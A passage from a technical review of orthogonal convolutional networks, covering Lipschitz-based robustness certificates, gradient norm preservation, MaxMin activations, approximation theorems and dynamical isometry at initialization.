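# Gradient norm preservation and depth in orthogonal convolutional networks

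## Robustness certificates from Lipschitz bounds, and what an orthogonal convolution is

Orthogonal convolutional networks are image classifiers whose layers preserve the length of a signal passing through them. Like any convolutional network, they process an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides a small grid of learned weights across its input. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Unlike an ordinary network, an orthogonal network limits by design how much each layer can amplify a small change in the image. Researchers want this limit partly because it lets them prove, for a given image, that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. They also want it because it should keep the training signal from fading as it travels back through the layers, a common obstacle to making networks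 deep.

### Adversarial examples and the Lipschitz constant

The demand for proofs of robustness comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered enough to change a network's answer but so slightly that a person may not notice. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), credits groups led by Biggio and Szegedy with discovering them independently. Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation. They treated the network as a cascade of operators, bounded how much each one could amplify a disturbance, and got very large bounds. Many later defences relied on tests against known attacks, and stronger or better-tuned attacks weakened them. A certified defence instead returns a guarantee along with the prediction.

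The quantity Szegedy's group bounded is the Lipschitz constant. For a function $f$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

The bars denote Euclidean length (the l2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $L$ is at most 1, the function is 1-Lipschitz, and its output never moves further than its input. For a linear layer, $L$ is the largest singular value of its matrix. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions.

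If one layer can stretch a distance by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together can stretch it by at most $L_1L_2$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the short proof. The product is only an upper bound on the pair's Lipschitz constant, because the two layers may not stretch most in the same direction. The exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard to compute, so in practice designers use the product.

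The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds grows exponentially with depth if each bound is above 1. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of a 40-layer network with a bound of 2.1 per layer. The product is $2.1^{40}$, or about $7.74\times10^{12}$, which is too large for a useful certificate. With 1-Lipschitz layers, the product stays at 1 at any depth, as Xu, Li and Li note in *LOT* (2022), so most of the field builds networks from 1-Lipschitz parts.

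### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose the highest logit exceeds the runner-up by a margin $m$. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $\varepsilon$ moves the vector of logits by at most $L\varepsilon$. To change the prediction, the attacker must bring the two logits level. The cheapest way is to push the top one down by $m/2$ and the runner-up up by $m/2$, which moves the logit vector by $\sqrt{(m/2)^2+(m/2)^2}=m/\sqrt2$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

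$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

and for a 1-Lipschitz network the certified radius is simply the margin divided by the square root of 2. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, prove a version that holds for other norms as well.

If a 1-Lipschitz network's two highest logits for an image are 1.0 and 0.7, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is $0.3/\sqrt2$, about 0.212. This exceeds 36/255 (about 0.141), the usual test radius in this literature, so the prediction is certified at that radius. It is not certified at 108/255 (about 0.424), which Xu's group also reports. These distances are small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, 36/255 corresponds to changing a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or changing all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by about two-thirds of a step each.

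A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau's group plot the margin around one image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

### Accuracy measures and datasets

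A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so when a network misclassifies an image by a wide margin, the wrong answer still receives a valid certificate. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. Certified accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

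Accuracy under attack is usually measured with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. An image that survives PGD may still fall to a better attack, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robustness, the share of images classified correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds against any such attack. One network that Li's group trained classified 72.16% of clean test images correctly and 64.12% under PGD, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 58.26%. Its true robustness at that radius therefore lies between 58.26% and 64.12%.

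That network was for CIFAR-10, the most common benchmark here. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and 10,000 of them form the test set. CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images, also with 500 training images each. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks typically take at 224 by 224 pixels. Certified models do much worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The robust orthogonal networks in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reach a certified accuracy of 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on ImageNet at the same radius.

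### A convolution is a large matrix

A convolution is linear, so a matrix can represent it. For a signal of length four and a kernel with two weights $a$ and $b$ that wraps around at the edge, the matrix is

$$\mathcal{K}=\begin{pmatrix} a & b & 0 & 0\\ 0 & a & b & 0\\ 0 & 0 & a & b\\ b & 0 & 0 & a\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row holds the same kernel, shifted one place from the row above. For images with several channels, blocks with this pattern sit inside larger blocks, forming the "doubly block-Toeplitz" matrix that *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses. Its size depends on the image as well as the kernel. A 3-by-3 convolution with 32 input and 32 output channels has 9,216 weights, but on a 32-by-32 image its matrix has 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns, which makes more than a billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

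An orthogonal convolution is one whose full matrix $\mathcal{K}$ is orthogonal. When the input and output have the same size, this means $\mathcal{K}^T\mathcal{K}=\mathcal{K}\mathcal{K}^T=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so all singular values equal 1. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use the equivalent definition that every input has the same norm as its output. When the sizes differ, only one of the two equations can hold. If the output is larger, the columns of $\mathcal{K}$ can be orthonormal, and the layer still preserves every norm. If the output is smaller, the rows can be orthonormal. The layer is then still 1-Lipschitz, but it maps some nonzero inputs to zero because $\mathcal{K}$ has more columns than rows.

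Wang's group prove that reshaping the kernel into a matrix with one row per filter and making that matrix orthogonal is necessary for an orthogonal convolution but not sufficient, because filters at overlapping positions must also be orthogonal to each other. In the example above, when $a=b=1/\sqrt2$, the reshaped kernel is a single row of length 1, so it meets the first condition. But the convolution turns the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2, into a signal of length $2\sqrt2$, and it turns the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) into zero. This happens because neighbouring rows of $\mathcal{K}$ overlap, and their inner product is 1/2 instead of 0. Orthogonality of the kernel and orthogonality of the convolution coincide only when the kernel moves by its own width at each step, so that no positions overlap.

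Dividing the kernel by another $\sqrt2$ makes the example 1-Lipschitz, but the layer still maps the alternating signal to zero. The shortcut can therefore give a valid certificate for a layer that does not preserve norms.

A genuine orthogonal convolution can be very simple. With two channels, a layer may shift the first channel one pixel sideways and leave the second where it is. That only rearranges numbers, so lengths cannot change. Learning a rich family of such layers is harder, and four constructions recur in the literature:

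- BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization), from Li's group, composes many small orthogonal convolutions of the shift-and-stay kind, mixed across channels, into one kernel of the desired size.
- The Cayley layer of Trockman and Kolter moves the convolution into the frequency domain, where it splits into many small matrices, and makes each of them orthogonal with a classical formula, the Cayley transform.
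- SOC (skew orthogonal convolution), from Singla and Feizi, takes the matrix exponential of a convolution whose matrix equals minus its own transpose, and approximates it with a finite number of terms.
- LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training), from Xu's group, starts with an unconstrained kernel $V$ and normalizes it to $(VV^T)^{-1/2}V$, again in the frequency domain.

### Gradients, skip connections and batch normalization

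Training adjusts each weight using the gradient of the loss, the vector of derivatives that measures how the loss would respond to small changes. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first. Each layer has a Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. If $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output, the gradient at its input is $J^Tg$. The gradient that reaches the first layer has therefore been multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of every layer above it.

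A 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten the backpropagated gradient but never lengthen it. If each of 40 layers shortens it by a tenth, only about 1.5% of its length is left at the first layer, and the early layers hardly learn. A strict Lipschitz bound worsens this vanishing-gradient problem because no layer can lengthen the gradient to compensate. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on certified object detection, points out that capping only the largest singular value does not help, because the smaller ones still shrink the gradient. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1, so when it is combined with an activation function that only reorders its inputs, it passes the gradient back at full length, as the next section explains.

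Ordinary deep networks counter vanishing gradients with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, giving $x+f(x)$, so that part of the gradient travels back without passing through $f$. But when two functions are summed, their Lipschitz bounds add, so the sum can have a constant of 2 even if $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. Twenty such blocks give a bound of $2^{20}$, about a million. Halving the sum restores a bound of 1, but the block then generally shortens gradients again, because the average of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either unless they point the same way.

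Batch normalization, the other common aid, divides each channel by its standard deviation across a batch of images. Where that deviation is 0.1, the layer multiplies differences by ten, and a learned scale can multiply them further. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, write that batch normalization "destroys Lipschitz control". Their replacement subtracts the mean without rescaling, and subtracting a constant does not change distances.

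Li's group left out both skip connections and batch normalization. They argued that this did little harm, because both mainly help stabilize training, and layers that preserve gradients already do that.

The certified accuracy of plain orthogonal networks, those without skip connections, stops rising somewhere between 10 and 20 layers and then falls. If the argument so far is right, added depth should not cause this decline. The Lipschitz bound stays at 1, the certificate formula does not change, and the gradient has the same norm at the first layer as at the last. Extra layers should not reduce what the network can express either. An added layer can in principle be the identity, which is itself an orthogonal convolution, and the usual activation sorts pairs of values, so applying it again to sorted pairs changes nothing. The 1-Lipschitz bound alone does not seem to be the cause, since *LipNeXt*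 (2026), a 1-Lipschitz design without convolutions, reports consistent gains as its networks grow deeper and wider.

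## Layer-by-layer theory: how gradients shrink and how orthogonal layers preserve them

The expectation that orthogonal networks can grow deep rests on an argument about single layers. Number the layers of a network from 1 to $L$, and let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of layer $k$ for a given image. If $g_L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the gradient at the image is

$$g_0 = J_1^T J_2^T \cdots J_L^T\, g_L .$$

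When every layer is 1-Lipschitz, no $J_k$ has a singular value above 1, and neither does its transpose. Each step of backpropagation therefore satisfies

$$\|g_{k-1}\|_2 = \|J_k^T g_k\|_2 \le \|g_k\|_2 .$$

Li and colleagues call the resulting loss of length gradient norm attenuation.

A gradient that loses a tenth of its length at each of 40 layers, as in the earlier example, keeps about 1.5% of its original length. ReLU, the most common activation function, shrinks the gradient more. It sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones unchanged, so its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. If half the units are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over all units, ReLU removes half of the squared norm and multiplies the length by $1/\sqrt2$. Forty such layers leave $2^{-20}$ of the original length, about one millionth. A ReLU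 network without a Lipschitz constraint avoids this shrinkage because its weight matrices can amplify the gradient.

Attenuation also weakens the certificates. The same Jacobians, multiplied without the transposes, determine how the logits respond to a small change in the image. If that response is far weaker than the constraint allows, the network has trouble producing a large margin between classes. The certified radius is then small, because it is still calculated with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

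### Spectral normalization and orthogonalization

Spectral normalization is the way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz with the least computation. It divides the weight matrix by its largest singular value, so a matrix with singular values 2, 1 and 0.2 becomes one with 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The layer meets the bound, but a gradient along the third singular direction loses nine-tenths of its length.

Training could in principle raise the smaller values to 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, in which Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) set out the theory for fully connected networks, reports that this rarely happens. A two-by-two example from Li and colleagues shows how training can stall. Take a diagonal matrix with entries $x$ and $y$, require both to be at most 1, and maximize $2x+y$. The best answer is obviously $x=y=1$. Gradient ascent with step size $\alpha$ adds $2\alpha$ to $x$ and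 $\alpha$ to $y$, and normalization then divides both by the larger entry. Once $x$ has reached 1, the update for $y$ is

$$y \leftarrow \frac{y+\alpha}{1+2\alpha},$$

which settles at $y=0.5$. The gradient keeps pushing $y$ upwards, and the division keeps undoing the push. Normalizing inside the forward pass and differentiating through the division worked better in their experiments. Even so, many singular values in a convolution trained that way went to zero.

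All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1. Anil and colleagues obtain such a matrix with an iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. In its simplest form, it replaces a matrix $A$ with $A\left(I+\tfrac12(I-A^TA)\right)$, which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Four iterations take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Anil and colleagues ran two or three iterations in each forward pass during training and fifteen or more at the end, when the matrix has to be closer to orthogonal.

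### MaxMin

Orthogonal weights do not help if the activation between them discards gradient. Anil and colleagues therefore proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is MaxMin, which Chernodub and Nowicki had introduced earlier under another name:

$$\text{MaxMin}(x,y) = (\max(x,y),\ \min(x,y)).$$

The pair (5, 3) is already in order and stays as it is, so the Jacobian there is the identity. The pair (3, 5) becomes (5, 3), and the Jacobian is

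$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both are permutation matrices. If the gradient arriving from above is (0.6, −0.8), the swap sends down (−0.8, 0.6), and both vectors have length 1. Each derivative goes back to the unit that produced the corresponding value. MaxMin is still nonlinear because the input determines which permutation applies.

The two pieces of MaxMin differ by a reflection in the line $x=y$. *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) proves that a piecewise linear function that switches from one orthogonal matrix to another across a flat boundary is continuous only if the two matrices differ by a reflection in that boundary. The paper's Householder activations make the boundary learnable and include MaxMin as a special case.

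Estimating a Wasserstein distance tests how much of the permitted slope a network can use. The Wasserstein distance between two collections of images is the largest gap in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between them, so the gap produced by a 1-Lipschitz network is a lower bound on the distance. The best function has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, and a higher bound means that the network uses more of the permitted slope. Anil and colleagues trained fully connected networks to separate real images from the output of an image generator, using CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Li and colleagues did the same with convolutional networks on STL-10, a set of colour photographs, which they resized to 64 by 64 pixels.

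| Weights | Activation | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, fully connected | STL-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | ReLU | 0.95 | 1.12 | 7.06 |
| Orthogonal | ReLU | 1.40 | 1.39 | 8.28 |
| Spectral normalization | MaxMin | 1.36 | 1.62 | 7.39 |
| Orthogonal | MaxMin | 2.16 | 2.08 | 9.91 |

The scales differ between columns, so values can only be compared within a column. In all three columns, either change alone raises the estimate, and both together raise it most.

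### Why monotone activations lead to linear networks

Consider a single-output network in which every weight matrix has a largest singular value of at most 1 and every activation is monotone, 1-Lipschitz and applied to one unit at a time. Anil and colleagues proved that if the gradient of such a network has norm 1 at almost every input, the network is a linear function plus a constant. ReLU meets the conditions on the activation, so its weakness under a norm constraint does not come from poor training.

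The proof works backwards from the output. Let $w$ be the last row of weights, $D$ the diagonal matrix of activation derivatives just before it, and $M$ the Jacobian of everything earlier. The gradient is $wDM$, so

$$1=\|wDM\|_2\le\|wD\|_2\,\|M\|_2\le\|wD\|_2\le\|w\|_2\le 1 .$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them equals 1 as well. In particular $\|w\|_2^2-\|wD\|_2^2=0$, which written out by units is

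$$\sum_i (1-d_i^2)\,w_i^2=0 .$$

No term can be negative, so every term is zero. Any unit that affects the output, meaning $w_i\neq0$, must therefore have $d_i^2=1$. For an increasing activation the derivative lies between 0 and 1, so $d_i=1$ at almost every input and the activation at most adds a constant. The last two linear layers then merge into one. Repeating the argument backward through the layers reduces the whole network to a single linear map.

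The theorem implies that no ReLU network under this constraint can exactly represent the absolute value function, which is nonlinear and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The theorem does not apply to MaxMin, which acts on pairs of units, or to the absolute value used as an activation, which is not monotone. Under the Euclidean constraint, these two activations are equally expressive.

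A companion theorem justifies restricting the weights to orthogonal matrices. If a norm-constrained network has unit gradient norm almost everywhere, one can set every singular value of every weight matrix to 1 without changing the function. Because backpropagation preserves the gradient's norm in such a network, the gradient has no component along any direction with a singular value below 1, so raising that value to 1 doesn't change the function.

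Both theorems assume a gradient of exactly 1, which a classifier does not need. Anil and colleagues tested whether the tension also appears in ordinary classification by training MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and an overall Lipschitz constant of 10. The singular values of the ReLU network's Jacobian were spread between 4 and 8, while those of the GroupSort network lay between 9 and 10. After rescaling, the GroupSort network was therefore close to dynamical isometry, a property of whole networks discussed in the next section. Tightening the Lipschitz constraint on ReLU networks made more of their units positive on most images. In the worst case, about 10% of units were always active and therefore acted linearly.

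They also compared depths, using a high-dimensional cone as the target function, on which a perfect network scores 1. In 512 dimensions, going from 3 layers to 7 raised the score of ReLU networks from 0.46 to 0.49 and that of MaxMin networks from 0.72 to 0.88. In 128 dimensions, ReLU and MaxMin networks gained about equally from the extra layers, though MaxMin networks already scored 0.87 with 3. Networks that sort the entire layer scored 1.00 at both depths. At least in this small setting, added depth helped a gradient-preserving network, as the theory predicts.

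### Which functions these networks can approximate

Proving that MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function takes more than ruling out one obstacle. Anil and colleagues proved that they can do so as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs, but only for networks whose weights satisfy particular norm constraints. The theorem covers fully connected networks with one output and GroupSort in groups of two. In every weight matrix after the first, the absolute values in each row may sum to at most 1, which bounds the matrix ∞-norm. The first matrix has a bound on a mixed norm that depends on how one measures distances between inputs. For Euclidean distance, each of its rows may have length at most 1.

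The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating functions. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions. It must contain a function through any two points consistent with the Lipschitz bound, and it must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its functions. A single linear layer meets the first condition. Running two networks side by side, feeding their outputs into MaxMin and keeping the larger or the smaller meets the second. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) later applied the same criterion to a residual design.

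The side-by-side construction fails if every matrix must instead have a largest singular value of at most 1, as in orthogonal networks. Both networks read the same input, so their first matrices are stacked vertically, and the stacked matrix can exceed the bound. For example, stacking the row (1, 0) on itself gives a singular value of $\sqrt2$. Anil's group left this case open. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) points out that practitioners rarely use the ∞-norm constraint, which the theorem relies on.

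Under that constraint, ReLU networks cannot approximate $|x|$ to arbitrary accuracy, while a sorting network can compute it by forming the pair $(x,-x)$ and picking the larger. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) show in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* that, for functions of $q$ variables with bounded first derivatives, a sorting network of fixed width reaches error $\epsilon$ with a depth proportional to $\epsilon^{-q}$. Halving the error then takes four times the depth for two variables and about a thousand times for ten. This guarantee covers every function in a very broad class, and real image problems may be far easier. Still, it shows that knowing a network can approximate a function in the limit is little help in choosing between 10 and 40 layers.

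*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) settled the Euclidean case in November 2026 with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. It showed that plain ReLU networks whose matrices have singular values of at most 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set, including functions with many outputs. This is compatible with the linearity theorem, which concerns exact representation. Such a ReLU network cannot equal $|x|$, but it can come arbitrarily close while its slope stays slightly below 1.

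In Goujon's construction, depth compensates for the slope lost to ReLU. The network moves a set of sample points from their inputs towards their target outputs in $J$ small steps, each of which shrinks distances slightly. The final output is the target multiplied by $\cos(\pi/2J)^J$, which is about 0.88 for 10 steps and 0.988 for 100. Each step needs many layers of its own. The proof gives no upper bound on the depth and does not address whether gradient descent could find such a network.

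The result extends to MaxMin networks under the same constraint, because MaxMin applied to the pair $(x,0)$ returns ReLU($x$) as its first value. The matrices may still have singular values below 1, so this is a theorem about norm-constrained networks in general, not strictly orthogonal ones.

MaxMin networks also cannot represent some 1-Lipschitz functions exactly. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, proved that no MaxMin network under the Euclidean constraint can equal a zigzag that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −1/2 and 1/2, and rises again. They also trained small networks to fit the zigzag on the interval from −3 to 3, and concluded from the poor fit that even approximation seemed impossible. Goujon's theorem implies that a large enough MaxMin network can approximate it, so the poor fit must come from the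 size of their networks (three layers of width 40) or from their training.

### From matrices to convolutions

Li and colleagues carried this programme over to convolutional networks. They call a layer gradient norm preserving if

$$\|J^Tg\|_2=\|g\|_2\quad\text{for every vector } g$$

of the size of its output. A looser definition would require this only for gradients that actually arise in training. The strict one has the advantage that two layers that satisfy it can always follow one another, and the combination satisfies it too.

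Their BCOP construction supplies the convolutions and MaxMin the activation, but other standard components also had to change. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros so that the kernel can run up to the edge. Consider a one-dimensional kernel with three blocks of weights $A_{-1}$, $A_0$ and $A_1$. In the middle of the signal, orthonormal rows require

$$A_{-1}A_{-1}^T+A_0A_0^T+A_1A_1^T=I .$$

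At the first position, $A_{-1}$ falls on the padding and drops out of the sum, but the remaining two terms must still add up to $I$. So $A_{-1}$ is zero, and the same argument at the last position shows that $A_1$ is zero. With zero padding, then, each output of an orthogonal convolution can depend on only one input position. Li's group therefore wrap the image around at its edges. They also replace pooling and strides, which reduce resolution by merging or discarding values, with a step that rearranges each two-by-two patch of pixels into four channels without losing information.

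### Layers that change dimension

Under the strict definition, a layer cannot have more outputs than inputs. Suppose a layer takes $n$ numbers to $m$ numbers, so that $J$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Preserving the length of every gradient means that $g^TJJ^Tg=g^Tg$ for every $g$, which holds exactly when $JJ^T=I$. The rows of $J$ must therefore be orthonormal, and $m$ orthonormal rows fit into $n$ dimensions only if $m\le n$.

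A layer that increases the dimension therefore loses some gradients completely. The simplest example maps one number to two, sending $x$ to $(x/\sqrt2,\,x/\sqrt2)$, which preserves the length of every input. In the backward pass, the gradient (1, −1) becomes zero, while (1, 1) becomes $\sqrt2$ and keeps its full length. In the larger CIFAR-10 network of Li and colleagues, the first convolution turns 3 channels into 32, which takes 3,072 numbers to 32,768. A gradient in a random direction would keep on average 3/32 of its squared norm when passing back through this layer, or about 31% of its length.

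This loss is less serious than it sounds. The lost part of the gradient corresponds to a change in the layer's output that no change in its input could produce, so earlier layers could not have used it. Also, in most of the networks that Li's group trained, only the first layer increases the dimension, and no trainable weights come before it.

Layers that reduce the dimension lose some inputs on the forward pass, but they can pass every gradient back at full length. Prach and Lampert's image classifiers both increase and reduce the dimension. They first widen the image by appending channels of zeros, and the backward pass drops the part of the gradient that belongs to those channels. Later, they discard half the channels before each reduction in resolution, which loses part of the signal but none of the gradient. Only a layer with equal input and output sizes can preserve the length of every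 input and every gradient.

### The gradient that reaches the weights

So far, "gradient" has meant the derivative of the loss with respect to the values passing through the network. Training updates the weights using a different gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights.

For a linear layer $z=Wx$ with gradient $g$ at its output, the derivative with respect to the entries of $W$ is the matrix $gx^T$, whose length is $\|g\|_2\|x\|_2$. If $W$ were free, a preserved $g$ would guarantee a sizeable update whenever the input is not small. But $W$ must stay orthogonal, and most changes to an orthogonal matrix would spoil that. Brau and colleagues give the formula for the part of the gradient that respects the constraint. For a square matrix and a single image, its length works out as

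$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|g\|_2\,\|x\|_2\,|\sin\varphi| ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the layer's input $x$ and the gradient $W^Tg$ that it passes down. An orthogonal matrix can turn a vector but cannot stretch it. If the loss would fall only by making the layer's output longer or shorter, the sine is zero and the weights receive no update, although the backpropagated gradient has its full length. Contributions from different images in a batch, and from different positions in a convolution, can also cancel each other.

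In most orthogonal layers, the optimizer adjusts unconstrained parameters $\theta$, and a fixed map converts them into an orthogonal weight. Backpropagation must also pass through this map, which can change the gradient's length arbitrarily. For example, Björck's procedure returns the same orthogonal matrix for $\theta$ and $10\,\theta$. Both give the same layer and the same backpropagated gradient, but the gradient with respect to the parameters is ten times smaller at $10\,\theta$.

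*Improved techniques for deterministic l_2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) derives both gradients for SOC, the layer built from a matrix exponential. The gradient with respect to the layer's input is the incoming gradient times the transpose of an orthogonal matrix (up to the truncation of the series), so its norm is preserved. The gradient with respect to the raw parameters is a sum of several terms, each an outer product minus its own transpose, and its norm is not guaranteed to be preserved. Replacing this sum with a single term hardly affected performance. In a network with 41 SOC layers, this and the paper's other changes cut the time for one pass through the training data from 156 to 106 seconds. Training can thus still work with some distortion in the parameter gradient, but the norm-preservation argument does not establish that gradient's size or accuracy.

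### When the loss gradient itself is small

Preserving the norm of a gradient does not help if the gradient starts out near zero. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the logits has length $\sqrt2/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the correct class. This is 0.38 at a margin of 1 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. With the hinge loss in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an image's gradient drops to zero once the correct logit exceeds all others by 0.7071, which certifies a radius of 0.5.

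Singla and colleagues regard this as a flaw of cross-entropy for certified training, since the network might be able to reach larger margins, but the loss no longer rewards them. For correctly classified images, they subtract $\gamma$ times the certified radius from the loss. This term adds a gradient of constant length $\gamma$, however large the margin is.

A small gradient norm at the first layer can result either from attenuation or from a nearly satisfied loss, whose gradient is small to begin with. Comparing the norm across layers distinguishes the two causes. Attenuation shrinks the gradient towards the input, while a nearly satisfied loss leaves it equally small at every layer.

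### What a preserved norm does not guarantee

A network of orthogonal matrices with no activations between them preserves the norm of every gradient exactly at any depth. However, the product of orthogonal matrices is itself an orthogonal matrix, so the whole network is equivalent to a single orthogonal layer. Preserving gradient norms therefore does not ensure that more layers add anything or that the gradient points in a useful direction.

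An ablation by Li and colleagues supports the same point with real images. They froze the orthogonal convolutions at their random starting values and trained only the fully connected layers at the end. The frozen layers preserve norms as well as trained ones, but on CIFAR-10 the larger network's certified accuracy at 36/255 was 27.47%, compared with the 58.26% already reported for the fully trained version. The smaller network, which has two convolutions instead of four, reached 36.44% when frozen. The untrained layers therefore preserved norms without preserving what the classifier needed. The network with more of these layers had lower accuracy, although the two networks also differed in width.

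Optimization can be hard for reasons unrelated to the gradient's norm. Li and colleagues proved that the set of orthogonal convolutions of a given size is disconnected. In one dimension, with kernel size $K$ and $n$ channels, it has $2(K-1)n+2$ separate pieces, or 130 for a kernel of size 3 with 32 channels. Because gradient descent moves continuously, it cannot cross from one piece to another, so the starting point determines which layers are reachable. Doubling the number of channels lets a single piece represent everything their construction could represent before, but requires four times as many parameters.

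The last layer has one row for each class, and these rows must stay perpendicular to each other, so changing one forces changes in the others. Singla and colleagues argue that the network therefore loses part of what it has learned about other classes, especially with 100 classes. They let each row change direction independently, adjusted the certificate to match, and kept the earlier layers orthogonal. This raised certified accuracy by 4.71 percentage points in a 15-layer network on CIFAR-100.

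The theory does not cover generalization, because the Jacobians describe how a network responds at one input, not whether its answer is right on new images. Prach and Lampert remark that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting their training data than generalizing from it. If so, overfitting is unlikely to explain why plain networks lose accuracy as layers are added, and their training accuracy should fall along with their test accuracy.

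## Random-matrix theory: dynamical isometry in deep networks at initialization

An older line of research arrived at orthogonal matrices while looking for good random weights to start training from. It places no limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, and training can move the weights anywhere afterwards. Where the previous section followed the gradient through one layer at a time, this research studies the Jacobian of the whole network,

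$$J = J_L J_{L-1}\cdots J_1 ,$$

and how its singular values spread out as the number of layers $L$ grows.

### Learning time in deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, began with networks that have no activation functions. Such a network is equivalent to a single matrix, but training it is still a nonlinear problem because the effect of changing one layer's weights depends on the weights of all the others. Deep linear networks therefore isolate the effect of depth on training speed.

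Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that split the network into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, and its strength $u$ is the product of one number per layer. Training has to bring $u$ to a target value $s$. If all $n$ weight matrices start with equal strengths, gradient descent with small steps follows

$$\tau\,\frac{du}{dt} = n\,u^{2-2/n}\,(s-u),$$

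where $1/\tau$ is the learning rate. The factor $n$ makes a deeper network learn faster at a fixed learning rate. But the best learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the two effects cancel. Even an infinitely deep network then needs only a finite number of extra steps compared with a shallow one. The delay is roughly proportional to $s/u_0$, where $u_0$ is the starting strength, so the modes must not start near zero.

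To test this, they trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on MNIST and picked the fastest of 20 learning rates at each depth. With random orthogonal starting matrices, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error did not grow with depth. With ordinary random matrices, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, the number kept growing. The difference was modest at around six layers, a common depth in large applications at the time. Each step still takes more computation in a deeper network. The target error was also far worse than nonlinear networks achieve, so the experiment is evidence only about training speed.

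Both kinds of starting matrix preserve a gradient's length on average, so the average cannot explain the difference. Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to the spread of the singular values. They introduced the term dynamical isometry for the property that as many singular values of $J$ as possible lie close to a common constant, which later work sets to 1.

### Critical initialization

In a nonlinear network, even getting the average right takes some care. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens in very wide networks with random weights, using an approach known as mean-field theory. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width of the layer below, and each bias from one with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The values that enter the activation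 function $\phi$ then also follow a normal distribution, whose variance often settles at a fixed value $q^*$ within about four layers. From there on, a single number describes how a layer treats a small disturbance:

$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

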